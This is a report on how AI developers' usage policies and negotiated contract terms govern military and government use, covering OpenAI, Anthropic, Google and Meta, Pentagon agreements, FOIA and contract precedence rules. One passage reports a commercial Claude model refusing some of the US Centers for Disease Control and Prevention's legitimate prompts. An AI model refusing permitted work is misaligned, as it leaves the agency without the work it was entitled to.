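# AI companies' usage policies and contract terms for government and military customers as public records

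## The kinds of record and how they can hold someone to account

Companies that build artificial intelligence sell access to their models under written rules. These are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. Most customers accept a standard set of published rules, but a ministry or an armed force often negotiates its own terms, which may differ from the published rules in ways that outsiders cannot see. In early 2026 a disagreement over such terms between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) went to court.

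Outsiders have few other written sources on military AI. In *The Business of Military AI*, a Brennan Center for Justice report, Toh and Ayoub (2026) found that Congress and the public often cannot learn even which types of system the Pentagon is adopting or how well they work. The military keeps its inventories of AI projects secret, and defence bodies with intelligence missions may classify their spending.

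### The July 2025 agreements

Most of the evidence comes from four agreements the Pentagon made in the summer of 2025. On 14 July its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. CDAO (2025) said the awards were for developing "agentic AI workflows", sequences of tasks a model carries out with some independence. The announcement did not specify which missions these workflows would support, as Albon (2025) pointed out the next day in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*.

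Only three of the four "July 2025" awards were announced that month. OpenAI's appears in the Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025*, one of the notices in which the Pentagon lists its larger awards. The other three are in *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025*, where the third recipient is AIQ Phase LLC. The notice doesn't mention xAI, but AIQ Phase is almost certainly the entity through which xAI contracts, because the date, the value and the description of the work all match, and xAI is the only one of the four companies otherwise missing from the two notices.

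The $200 million is a ceiling, the most the government may spend. The sum it legally committed at the start, or "obligated", was $1,999,998 for each company, about one per cent of the ceiling. At the end of March 2026, HigherGov, a commercial site that republishes federal spending records, still showed about $2 million obligated to OpenAI, with the end date moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The same record lists the award's potential value as $1,999,999. Someone who looked only at the spending data would see a small prototype project worth about a hundredth of the figure in the press release. Neither source includes any conditions on how the military may use the models.

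All four are other transaction agreements, which the Pentagon uses in place of ordinary contracts. *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), explains the difference. An ordinary federal purchase follows the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a long rulebook with standard terms. An other transaction agreement falls outside it, so officials and the company negotiate each term from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". Congress first allowed these agreements in 1989 for defence research, and later extended them to prototypes and production. They are meant to attract firms that do not normally sell to the government and that dislike its rules on cost accounting and intellectual property. If a company won its prototype agreement in a competition and completes the work, the Pentagon may give it the follow-on production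 work without another competition.

The Pentagon's obligations under other transaction agreements rose from $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2016 to over $18 billion in 2024, and an executive order of April 2025 directed it to prefer them. GAO warned that these agreements could reduce accountability and transparency. They also make the terms of an AI deal harder to learn. An ordinary contract's standard clauses are printed in a public regulation, so a reader can guess at much of the contract without seeing it, but for an other transaction agreement the reader needs the document itself.

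### Five kinds of document

Five kinds of document bear on what a government customer may do with a model. They differ in who writes them and in their legal force, though people often quote them interchangeably.

| Document | Who writes it | Whom it binds | Who can normally read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usage policy | The company | Customers who accept it in their terms | Anyone |
| Government exception | The company | The company and the government customers it selects | Anyone, if the company publishes it; the customers' names may stay private |
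| Signed contract | The company and the agency | Both | The parties, unless someone releases, leaks or sues for it |
| Contract modification | The company and the agency | Both, once signed | As for the contract |
| Company's public account of a contract | The company | Nobody, as a contract term | Anyone |

A usage policy, also called an acceptable use policy, is a company's published set of rules on what customers may do with its models. Companies defend these rules by saying they know their own products best. Anthropic argued in a court complaint that it based its restrictions on its "unique understanding of Claude's risks and limitations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label*. The Pentagon, as quoted by Toh and Ayoub, says it should be "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". A usage policy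 binds a customer, including a government, only if the customer has agreed to it, and the company can usually rewrite it later.

A government exception is a change to the usage policy that applies only to named or selected government customers. It lets a company keep a general ban for the public while relaxing it for an intelligence agency, for example. The published policy is still accurate for nearly every reader, but it no longer describes the rules for that agency, which may be the customer readers care about most.

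The signed contract determines what the parties have promised each other, as does an other transaction agreement. Either can adopt, alter or set aside the usage policy. A contract modification is a signed change to an existing contract, with a number such as "P00003". The terms in force are the original text plus every later change, so someone who had obtained only OpenAI's June 2025 agreement would not know the terms the company accepted in February 2026, when it agreed to put its models on classified networks.

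*Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI's post of 28 February describing those February terms, is a good example of a company's own account. It listed three uses the company would not permit and quoted two paragraphs of the contract. On 2 March OpenAI added two more clauses, which it had agreed with the Pentagon since the first version. Quotations are better evidence than a paraphrase because readers can examine the wording. But OpenAI chose the passages, and a clause elsewhere in a contract can define a word in the quoted part or limit its reach. OpenAI has not released the full text, and did not provide it to reporters at the news outlet The Intercept when they pursued the matter.

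The main legal route to the contracts is the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The Department of Defense's rule on handling requests, *DoD Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Program*, explains that any person has a right to federal agency records and can enforce that right in court, unless one of nine exemptions or three special exclusions for law enforcement records applies. A requester describes the records wanted, and the agency searches for them, blacks out what it considers exempt and releases the rest. A requester who gets a refusal, or no answer, can sue. Other transaction agreements are not bound by the procurement rulebook, but they are still agency records. A FOIA lawsuit produced more than 400 pages on the four deals, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Officials had heavily redacted many of those pages, citing military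 secrecy and corporate confidentiality. FOIA does not cover records that only the company holds, such as its internal tests or its logs of what a customer typed.

### From a document to a consequence

Publishing a document does not by itself hold anyone to account. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office or a single journalist.

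A relationship must meet every part of the definition to count as accountability. It does not qualify if the actor explains itself to people who have no power to question it, or if the forum's judgement can have no consequences. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible, and counts informal ones such as damaging publicity. The forum need not impose them itself. An ombudsman, for example, can expose mismanagement and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister. Bovens calls freedom of information laws "very important prerequisites" of accountability, but not accountability itself, because openness does not guarantee that any particular body will scrutinise what is disclosed.

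Bovens was writing about the European Union's institutions, but the definition also applies reasonably well to a private supplier and helps sort the five kinds of document. A company's blog post about its contract fits the definition poorly, because the company was free to publish it or not, it addressed the public at large, and no reader could compel a reply. It fits somewhat better when a reporter follows up with questions, since Bovens accepts that an obligation to explain can be informal. A contract that a judge has ordered a party to produce fits much better, because the judge can ask about it and rule on it.

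Accountability in this sense also concerns past conduct. Policies and contracts mostly set rules in advance. They give a forum a standard to judge conduct against, but they contain hardly any facts about what a military unit then did with the model. Someone who has a complete, unredacted contract may still not know whether anyone broke it.

Even when a forum has the facts, it must decide whose conduct to examine. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A company trains the model, another firm may build it into a larger system, a contracting office agrees the terms and an operator types the request. Courts often avoid this problem by holding the organisation responsible as a whole instead of looking for the individual at fault.

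Other researchers have studied whether disclosure changes behaviour. *Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007) examines eighteen policies, fifteen American and three international, that require organisations to publish specific facts. The best-known success among them is the hygiene grade that restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to post in their windows since 1998. Inspectors elsewhere collected similar information but left it in government files, whereas passers-by in Los Angeles could see the grade before deciding whether to eat there. Early studies found that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that hygiene improved, and that fewer people went to hospital with food-related illness.

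Other policies had no effect, or changed behaviour without achieving their aim. Fung and colleagues concluded that disclosure worked only when it gave people facts they wanted "in times, places, and ways that enabled them to act". The organisations required to disclose then noticed what those people did and adjusted. Fung and colleagues studied mandatory disclosure about products, services and risks, which they distinguished from general right-to-know laws such as FOIA, so applying their finding to military contracts is an argument by analogy.

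The analogy is still useful, mostly because AI contracts lack so many of the conditions that help disclosure work. Citizens do not choose between armies based on their AI contracts. The papers on the four agreements became public more than a year after the companies signed, often with the most contested passages blacked out. The closer parallel in the book is the disclosure of mortgage lending and toxic pollution, where the readers who mattered were community groups that used the figures to press banks and factories. For AI contracts, the readers with some power to act are legislators who control budgets, judges with a case before them, and perhaps a company's own staff and commercial customers. Whether a disclosure has any effect depends a good deal on whether it reaches one of them while the terms can still be changed.

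The company and the government may each have to answer for their conduct, and each is also a forum to which the other answers. OpenAI wrote that it could terminate its agreement if the Pentagon broke the terms. Termination is a consequence of the kind Bovens requires, but OpenAI would lose a customer. The Pentagon can drop a supplier, and it went further with Anthropic by designating the company a supply chain risk, a finding that a supplier's product could endanger national security systems. Neither party has much reason to make its complaints public while the relationship is going well.

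The same document can count against either the company or the government, depending on whether it was signed. A version of modification P00003 to OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon, which appears in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), provides for models with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they seldom decline a request. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that this was a draft and that the signed agreement has no such phrase. If OpenAI had signed that wording, the clause would be hard to reconcile with its public statement that it was unwilling to remove key technical safeguards for national security work. If the wording was only a proposal, it is evidence of what the Pentagon wanted from a supplier, and OpenAI can cite it as something it turned down.

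## What the published usage policies say about military and government use

Usage policies are the easiest of these documents to obtain, and readers can usually find old versions to compare line by line. Between January 2024 and February 2025, four large AI developers relaxed their written limits on military or intelligence work. OpenAI deleted a ban, Anthropic allowed for exceptions, Meta exempted the US government and its contractors, and Google withdrew a pledge. OpenAI and Anthropic have since written more detailed rules for ordinary customers, but each can still agree to different terms with a government.

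### OpenAI

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI prohibited "activity that has high risk of physical harm", including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". Two days later, *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (Biddle, 2024) reported that the company had removed the military example. The revised policy forbade customers to use the service "to harm yourself or others" and, according to Army Technology, gave developing or using weapons as an example.

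OpenAI gave two explanations for the change. Its spokesperson Niko Felix said it had rewritten the whole document to make the rules easy to remember and apply to any use. The Decoder noted that Felix declined to say whether the new text's ban on harming others covered military use in general. A spokesperson also told reporters that OpenAI was already working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on tools to secure open-source software, and that it was unclear whether the old rule against "military" use allowed this. The second explanation shows that OpenAI was considering which defence projects it could take on, as well as readability. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the industry, said the remaining language was vague and raised questions about enforcement.

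Suppose an army maintenance office wanted to use ChatGPT to summarise repair reports on its trucks. On 9 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy still listed "military and warfare" among its prohibited activities. The office's lawyer could have argued that summarising repair reports carries no high risk of physical harm, but the policy gave military activity as an example of that risk. OpenAI deleted the phrase the next day, and the office could then go ahead.

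The old phrase would plainly have covered a request from the office for a timetable for delivering shells to an artillery unit. Under the new wording, OpenAI has to decide whether planning the delivery amounts to using weapons or harming others. Both versions forbade designing the shell. The deletion therefore allowed routine support work and left uses closer to combat to the company's interpretation.

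OpenAI later added a ban on use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", which appears in a copy of its *Usage policies* printed on 3 October 2025. If truck repairs count as a national security purpose, the maintenance office now needs OpenAI's permission. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, adds law enforcement to that phrase and sets out how OpenAI grants exceptions to rules that would otherwise forbid a use. The company decides case by case, may require written terms, and limits each exception to the approved partner, use and conditions.

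Whatever the exception, national security customers must follow OpenAI's separate *Principles for National Security Partnerships*. In that document, the company refuses to support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement, and uses that evade the law or oversight. The ordinary usage policy forbids monitoring people's private information "without their authorization", so the person concerned has to agree. The principles forbid "unauthorized or unconstrained" domestic collection and monitoring but don't specify who must authorise it, and the natural reading is that a court order or a statute would be enough. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America* raised the same doubt about an earlier OpenAI ban on "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which may still allow legal monitoring.

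The rule on force also permits more than its heading suggests. OpenAI requires people to make informed decisions beforehand about the type of target, the area, the duration and other constraints, but it does not require a human decision on every action a system takes. Targeting-related uses are therefore "not categorically disallowed", although systems that automate much of the targeting process get closer scrutiny. In February 2026 OpenAI had announced an unqualified red line against using its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", and a spokesperson later repeated it to The Intercept. On a plain reading, the principles are looser, since they could permit a weapon that selects its own targets within limits a commander has set, if OpenAI judged the human control appropriate.

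OpenAI says it takes on this work because accountable democratic institutions should decide how governments use AI, and they cannot do so without access to it. It also argues that the balance of power could shift towards authoritarian states if the United States and its allies went without AI. It attributes its change in approach to better models, better safeguards and a changed threat environment. The company expects its decisions on individual requests to build up into a kind of "case law". It promises to share those precedents "with the company", meaning its own staff, but does not promise to publish them.

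### Anthropic

Anthropic limited military use by prohibiting particular activities. An early version of its policy prohibited businesses from covertly tracking people and listed "battlefield management applications" and predictive policing as examples. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2024), in force from 6 June that year, kept both examples. It also prohibited designing, producing or distributing weapons and other systems "designed to cause harm to or loss of human life". Police forces could not use Claude for "any official local, state or national law enforcement application", except for back-office work and analysing data to find missing people. The policy also prohibited anyone from using Claude to identify content for a government to censor. Anthropic's *Updating our Usage Policy* extended that rule to every country where the company permits use.

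The same 2024 policy lets Anthropic sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that adapt the restrictions to the customer's mission and legal powers, as long as the remaining restrictions and safeguards are adequate "in Anthropic's judgment". The 2026 version contains the same clause, word for word.

According to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, selected agencies could use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human trafficking, identify covert influence or sabotage campaigns, or get early warning of military activity. Anthropic presented this as a response to public servants' particular needs and legal authorities.

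As of December 2025, Anthropic's help page *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* limited these exceptions to models at AI Safety Level 2, a tier in Anthropic's own scale of risk. All the other restrictions remained, including those on weapons, domestic surveillance and "malicious cyber operations". In choosing agencies, Anthropic considered their legal authorities, the safeguards in place, how much independent and democratic oversight they faced, and whether they were willing to keep talking to the company.

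That page did not accurately reflect the Pentagon's terms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), found that by January 2026 the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted a policy with fewer restrictions than the commercial one. This policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, certain intelligence collection and "offensive cyber operations", but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

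Anthropic could defend the help page by pointing out that it introduced foreign intelligence analysis as an example, and by arguing that an operation ordered by a lawful authority is not "malicious". But most people who read that all other restrictions remained would have concluded that the military could not use Claude for hacking. That conclusion would have been wrong when they read the page, unless Anthropic changed the Pentagon's terms within a few weeks. The court based its finding on a declaration filed in Anthropic's lawsuit against the government.

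In August 2025 Anthropic announced a revised usage policy, effective 15 September, which removed the list of police exceptions because the list made it hard to see which uses were permitted. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) states, "This update does not change what is allowed or prohibited". That may be true of how its staff applied the rule, but the 2024 text prohibited any police use that did not fit an exception, while the current text allows any that does not fall under a listed prohibition. A police force that wants help writing a recruitment campaign, for example, no longer has to argue that this is back-office work.

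The latest revision, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), took effect on 12 November 2026. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) describes most of the changes as clarifications and says the company drew on misuse it had seen in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. The policy is now much more explicit about weapons. Customers may not develop or operate software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", or put weapons on drones. A contractor writing targeting software can no longer claim, as it could have in 2024, that it is making a program and someone else is making the weapon.

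Anthropic also widened its surveillance rule to cover tracking "through analysis of previously collected data". The 2024 ban on tracking someone's location or communications applied more clearly to live monitoring than to searches of existing records. Security agencies hold large stores of these records, and searching them for one person's movements can reveal as much as following that person.

The policy's restrictions on the arms trade became narrower. The 2024 text prohibited any marketing or distribution of weapons, whereas the current one prohibits acquiring, selling or transferring them illegally, so a licensed manufacturer could now reasonably ask Claude to write a sales brochure.

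Anthropic also lowered the threshold for acting against a customer. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the enforcement paragraphs and found that the old wording applied if Anthropic were to "learn" of a violation, while the new wording lets it act if it "suspects" one. The new version adds warnings and partial limits to the list of possible responses, alongside suspension and termination.

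### Google, Meta and other developers

Google's limits on military work began with a staff protest. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify objects in drone video, and Google supplied some of the technology. Several thousand employees signed a letter in 2018 asking the company to withdraw. Google decided not to renew the contract, and in June 2018 it published its AI Principles, in which it promised not to pursue weapons or other technologies mainly meant to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", or surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. It said at the time that it would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity and training.

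In February 2025 Google dropped both pledges. Demis Hassabis, head of its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, explained the new principles in a blog post. They cited global competition over AI, argued that democracies should lead its development, and called for companies and governments that share democratic values to work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. The revised principles still refer to international law and human rights, but they no longer list weapons or surveillance among the things Google will not build.

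The AI Principles restricted Google itself, whereas a usage policy restricts customers, who can break it. Nobody outside Google had signed the principles or could hold the company to them. Google's employees were best placed to object when it changed its position, since their protest had produced the pledges.

Meta's case differs because anyone can download its Llama models and run them on their own machines. The acceptable use policy attached to the Llama licence prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 Meta announced an exception for US agencies working on defence and national security, and for contractors including Lockheed Martin, Palantir and Anduril. It argued that the United States and its allies would benefit if American open models, rather than Chinese ones, became the world standard. A few days earlier Reuters had reported that researchers linked to China's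 military had built a tool on an older Llama model. Meta called that use unauthorised, but it could not cut off access to a model that had already been downloaded. The ban therefore mainly restrains organisations that care about complying with the licence, and the November exception was aimed at organisations of that kind.

Other suppliers set different limits. Amazon's responsible AI policy for its cloud services, as it stood in 2025, prohibited the use of AI to perform a lethal function in a weapon "without human authorization or control", which does not rule out weapons that have both. In May 2024, Microsoft barred US police departments from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition. xAI's short acceptable use policy, which took effect in January 2025, prohibited developing chemical and biological weapons and other weapons of mass destruction but contained no general ban on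 military use.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's rules at the end of 2026

The two most detailed policies took effect within eight days of each other.

| Subject | OpenAI, version of 20 November 2026 | Anthropic, version of 12 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No "weapons development, procurement, or use", conventional weapons included | No designing, making or testing of weapons; no targeting or fire-control software; no arming of drones |
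| Surveillance of a country's own people | No monitoring or profiling of private information without the person's authorisation; no mass domestic surveillance by government partners | No tracking of anyone without consent, live or from stored data |
| Intelligence work | Only after OpenAI's review and approval | No separate rule; the tracking ban applies unless a government contract changes it |
| Policing | Only after review and approval; no real-time biometric identification in public spaces; no crime prediction based solely on traits or profiling | No making or suggesting of decisions to investigate, arrest, charge or sentence; no predictive policing |
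| Automated decisions | No high-stakes actions without human review, including in national security and migration | In eleven areas, including public benefits and immigration status, a qualified person must review the recommendation and the person affected must know that AI was involved |
| Exceptions for governments | Case by case, within OpenAI's national security principles | By contract, if Anthropic judges the restrictions and safeguards adequate |

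OpenAI mainly requires customers to get its approval, while Anthropic relies on prohibitions that a contract can lift. The difference is clearest in policing. If a police force has OpenAI's approval, a detective may be able to ask an OpenAI model which of two suspects looks more promising, provided a person reviews the answer before anyone acts on it. Anthropic prohibits using Claude to suggest whom to investigate, even if a person reviews the suggestion.

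Anthropic's surveillance rule also protects more people. It applies to anyone who has not consented, wherever they live, whereas OpenAI's national security principles concern how a government treats people under its own jurisdiction. An intelligence agency's work abroad is therefore more likely to conflict with Anthropic's public rule than with OpenAI's principles, which helps explain why Anthropic chose to publish an exception for foreign intelligence analysis.

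### How outsiders notice a change

OpenAI's usage policy ends with a log of changes dating back to February 2021. The full entry for 10 January 2024 reads, "We've updated our Usage Policies to be clearer and provide more service-specific guidance." It doesn't mention that the update removed the ban on military use. Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* notes that the change mostly went unnoticed until The Intercept reported it. The entry for 21 October 2026 is much more useful. It mentions the approval requirement for national security and law enforcement, and OpenAI posted it thirty days before the new rules took effect.

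Anthropic archives old versions of its usage policy and links to the previous one from the top of the current page. Its version history lists five versions since September 2023, according to Rijo. The company announced its last two revisions about a month ahead, in posts that summarised the changes. Anthropic also offers to email customers when the policy changes, and OpenAI has a sign-up form for the same service.

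A company's summary of its policy changes can leave out one that matters. In 2025 a reporter at The Verge compared Anthropic's old and new policies for *Anthropic has new rules for a more dangerous AI landscape* and found an edit to the weapons rule that the company's announcement did not highlight. The new rule named some of the most dangerous weapons specifically. Since this made the rule more explicit, Anthropic had no obvious motive to hide the edit. Its staff probably highlighted what they thought customers would want to know, and a researcher interested in military use may want to know something else.

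Comparison therefore works best with both full texts. Copies can turn up in unexpected places. The October 2025 printout of OpenAI's policy is in the documentation of Databricks, a software company. Some firms now compare versions automatically. The commercial service behind ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy* had stored five versions of that policy and flagged the October 2026 revision as important.

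None of these methods detects a change to unpublished terms. An archive of Anthropic's public pages would have shown the same ban on malicious cyber operations before and after the company agreed to a looser rule for the Pentagon.

### What a policy is worth if its author can rewrite it alone

A usage policy is a weak promise about the future. Anthropic calls its own a "living document", OpenAI tells users that it updates its rules as it learns, and neither company needs anyone's consent to make changes. A customer who dislikes a new rule can leave, but a person worried about being the target of a military system has no such option. Four companies with different products and public reputations all relaxed their bans on military work within about thirteen months in 2024 and early 2025, which suggests that such bans are especially likely to be loosened.

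Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies military uses of data, told The Intercept that the Pentagon agreements showed how illusory the companies' published statements of values were. When OpenAI defended its own Pentagon agreement in February 2026, it criticised rivals for relying on usage policies as "their primary safeguards" in national security work. OpenAI had a deal to defend, so its comparison with competitors deserves some suspicion, but the underlying point is sound because a written rule does not stop a model from answering a request.

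The record suggests that the policies still have some value. Companies have tightened them as well as loosened them, as with Anthropic's rule on targeting software and OpenAI's approval requirement. Precise rules are also hard to drop unnoticed. Reporters could confront OpenAI in January 2024 because it had deleted the plain phrase "military and warfare" from its policy, and the company had to explain itself. If the old policy had only asked customers to act responsibly, OpenAI could have started selling to armed forces without changing it.

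In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, a guide for software teams, Cornelißen (2026) argues that even if most of Anthropic's latest revision only clarifies old practice, a client or a company's own lawyers can now cite the explicit wording against a team that ignores it. Because Anthropic has forbidden targeting software in writing, it would also find it harder to tell the public later that the matter had always been open.

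Exceptions are a more serious weakness than rewriting, because comparing old and new copies of the policy does not reveal them. Anthropic's published criteria for choosing agencies are sensible, but outsiders cannot tell whether the company applied them without knowing which agencies qualified and on what terms.

A company can prevent itself from dropping a usage limit on its own by putting the limit in a signed contract, which it can't change without the customer's agreement. This gives less protection when the customer is a military, because the military is the party most likely to want the limit removed.

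## How a usage policy enters a government contract, and how a contract can override it

For ordinary purchases, a usage policy can fairly easily become part of a US government contract, because federal rules direct agencies to start from the supplier's own terms. Those terms can still be overridden by a federal law, another part of the same contract, or a clause written to replace them.

### From the company's website to the contract

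Software companies normally sell their products under a commercial licence, which sets standard terms for how customers may use them. An AI company's terms usually require customers to follow the company's usage policy. Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, as rewritten in *FAR Overhaul*, directs agencies to buy commercial software "under licenses customarily provided to the public", as long as they are consistent with federal law and meet the government's needs. Agencies generally must not make a supplier give up rights in its software unless the supplier agrees.

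The Pentagon's supplement to the regulation has the same starting point. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 27*, in force since 1 February 2026, directs contracting officers to negotiate if they need more rights than the public gets. The resulting licence must list the software covered and specify the additional rights, so anyone who obtained such a contract could look for those rights in writing.

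These rules fit AI models imperfectly. They concern software, but many customers only send requests to a model on someone else's computers, which looks more like a service. The rules also may not apply to a model adapted for the military. The Pentagon treats a product as commercial if it needs only "minor modification", such as a change that leaves its civilian function largely intact. A more heavily altered model would come under different rules, which do not start from the public licence.

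The licence also has to be in the contract, normally as an addendum, but contracting officers do not always put it there. BSA, a trade association arguing for its software-company members, wrote in comments on proposed procurement rules that some officers are reluctant to attach commercial terms or do not realise that those terms can prevail over conflicting clauses. If the officer leaves the policy out, the company has to argue that the agency is bound by a web page it never signed.

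Attaching the policy to a contract also tends to fix the version that applies. Paul Courtney's *FAR Class Deviation (Number 25-21) for FAR Part 12* gave the Department of Homeland Security's buyers the rewritten standard clause for commercial purchases, 52.212-4, which allows changes to the contract "only by written agreement of the parties". If an agency had attached Anthropic's 2025 usage policy to such a contract, it could have argued that the older text still applied to it after Anthropic tightened its rule on targeting software in November 2026.

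### Which terms give way to federal law

Some standard licence terms have no effect against the government, even if an official accepts them. Many licences require the customer to cover the company's costs if a third party sues. A federal agency usually cannot promise that, because the Anti-Deficiency Act bars officials from committing money Congress has not provided. A clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, makes such promises unenforceable, along with terms on future fees and penalties that would break the same law. CustomsMobile's *Unenforceability of Unauthorized Obligations* reproduces the clause.

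The rewritten Part 12 also lists the paragraphs of clause 52.212-4 that buyers may not adapt to commercial practice. They cover assignments, disputes, payment, invoices, laws unique to government contracts, unauthorised obligations and audits by the Comptroller General, the head of GAO. None of them concerns what the customer may do with the product, so a licence that bans using a model for mass surveillance doesn't conflict with them. An agency that accepts such a licence unchanged accepts the ban.

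The company has less power to enforce the ban against a government customer. It can usually suspend an ordinary customer whom it suspects of breaking the rules, but the disputes paragraph requires a government contractor to "proceed diligently with performance" until the dispute is resolved. Roland Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* notes that commercial contracts seldom contain this duty, and applies it to Google's work on Project Maven. If that contract followed the standard rules and Google had stopped work because it believed the Pentagon was in breach, Google would probably have been in material breach itself.

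A supplier that stops work also risks a poor performance report. Pentagon officials report on each contractor's performance at least once a year, and other officials consult those reports when they choose future suppliers. As Trope points out, the reports are exempt from release under FOIA, so a company could lose later work over a dispute that the public never hears about.

### When two parts of a contract conflict

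A contract may include a usage policy that forbids something another term allows. An order-of-precedence clause settles the conflict by ranking the parts of the contract. GSA's version of clause 52.212-4 begins as follows.

| Rank | Part of the contract | Effect on an attached usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Schedule describing the supplies or services | Prevails over the policy |
| 2 | Paragraphs on disputes, payment and similar matters, and on unenforceable supplier terms | Prevail over the policy, including any right to suspend service that conflicts with the disputes paragraph |
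| 3 | Clause 52.212-5, on laws and executive orders | Prevails over the policy; the rewritten rules drop this clause from new contracts |
| 4 | Addenda, including software licences | The policy normally belongs here |
| 5 | Provisions from the original solicitation | The policy prevails |
| 6 | Remaining paragraphs of clause 52.212-4 | The policy prevails |

The ranking has been disputed for years. The General Services Administration proposed moving software licences to a different position, then restored them to fourth in its final rule. It also stated that its paragraph on unenforceable terms takes precedence over the supplier's agreement. In a 2019 notice, the Environmental Protection Agency complained that the governmentwide clause was "not clear on prevailing terms" and might let a supplier's agreement override the federal contract. It said officials and companies had to spend time negotiating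 around the problem.

Because of this ranking, the outcome can depend on which document contains a term. For example, an agency might buy access to a model and attach a policy that forbids fire-control software. If the schedule only lists a thousand user accounts, nothing in it contradicts the policy and the ban holds. But if the schedule describes "AI services for any lawful government purpose", the agency has a strong argument that it may write the software. In that case, someone who obtained only the addendum would wrongly conclude that the ban holds.

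A pending revision would weaken usage policies further. According to BSA, the proposed text ranks other clauses incorporated into the contract above addenda, and no longer mentions software licences by name. BSA was worried about intellectual property, but in AI contracts the change would also let a standard clause permitting any lawful use outrank an attached usage policy, even if nobody had written that clause into the schedule. The law firm Wiley's tracker, *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, lists a second round of proposals in September 2026 that includes Part 12 and its clauses.

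### Other transaction agreements

None of this applies automatically to an other transaction agreement, the form the Pentagon used for its four awards in the summer of 2025. The parties do not have to start from the public licence, and they can write their own order of precedence. The agreement requires work to continue during a dispute only if they include that term.

That freedom can favour either party. A company whose product the Pentagon badly wants can insist on usage limits and a right to terminate, while the Pentagon can insist on a clause that overrides the entire usage policy. OpenAI's stated right to terminate its agreement if the government breaks the terms could be stronger here than under an ordinary contract, but only if the agreement doesn't require OpenAI to keep performing during a dispute.

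### Platform partners and resellers

The military often gets a model through another company rather than directly from its developer. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon had since March 2025 used Claude Gov, Anthropic's models for national security customers, through the platform partners that accepted the looser usage policy. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that Claude was used on classified networks as part of the Maven toolkit from the data-analysis company Palantir.

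Such an arrangement involves at least two contracts. The developer licenses the model to the platform, and the platform sells its service to the military. A restriction in the first contract binds only the platform unless the platform repeats it in the second, which lawyers call "flowing down" a term. If the platform leaves it out, the developer may have a claim against the platform but probably has no contract claim against the military. A researcher therefore needs both contracts to tell whether a usage limit binds the military.

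A cloud provider can be in the same position as Palantir and may add its own acceptable use policy. Resellers also complicate matters because many agencies order software from GSA's schedules, a catalogue of contracts with terms negotiated in advance. The Department of War's software rules do not cover purchases through those schedules, so two offices in the same department could use the same model under different terms.

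A customer may also have a version of the model that doesn't suit its work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. The agency needed a change to its access as well as permission. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with outside partners and the government to resolve the problem, and nothing in the record suggested malice or negligence.

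### The "any lawful use" clause

An "any lawful use" clause removes the company's usage policy as a separate limit. If the policy forbids using the company's model to help select targets but the law allows it, the clause lets the military use the model that way. The government's own lawyers would normally be the first to decide whether a use is lawful, and the company may never learn that the question came up.

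The Pentagon was asking for such a term before the term became general policy. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic were discussing whether to offer Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's internal AI platform. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all usage restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Naming the contractors mattered because a permission limited to the department might have left a platform partner bound by the old policy.

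Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Pentagon's demand to be free of usage policy constraints a general order on 9 January 2026, in a memorandum to senior leaders and commanders titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). He gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until 8 July 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract through which the department buys AI services. The memorandum did not include the clause, and lawyers writing on LexBlog noted that the department had not yet released the wording.

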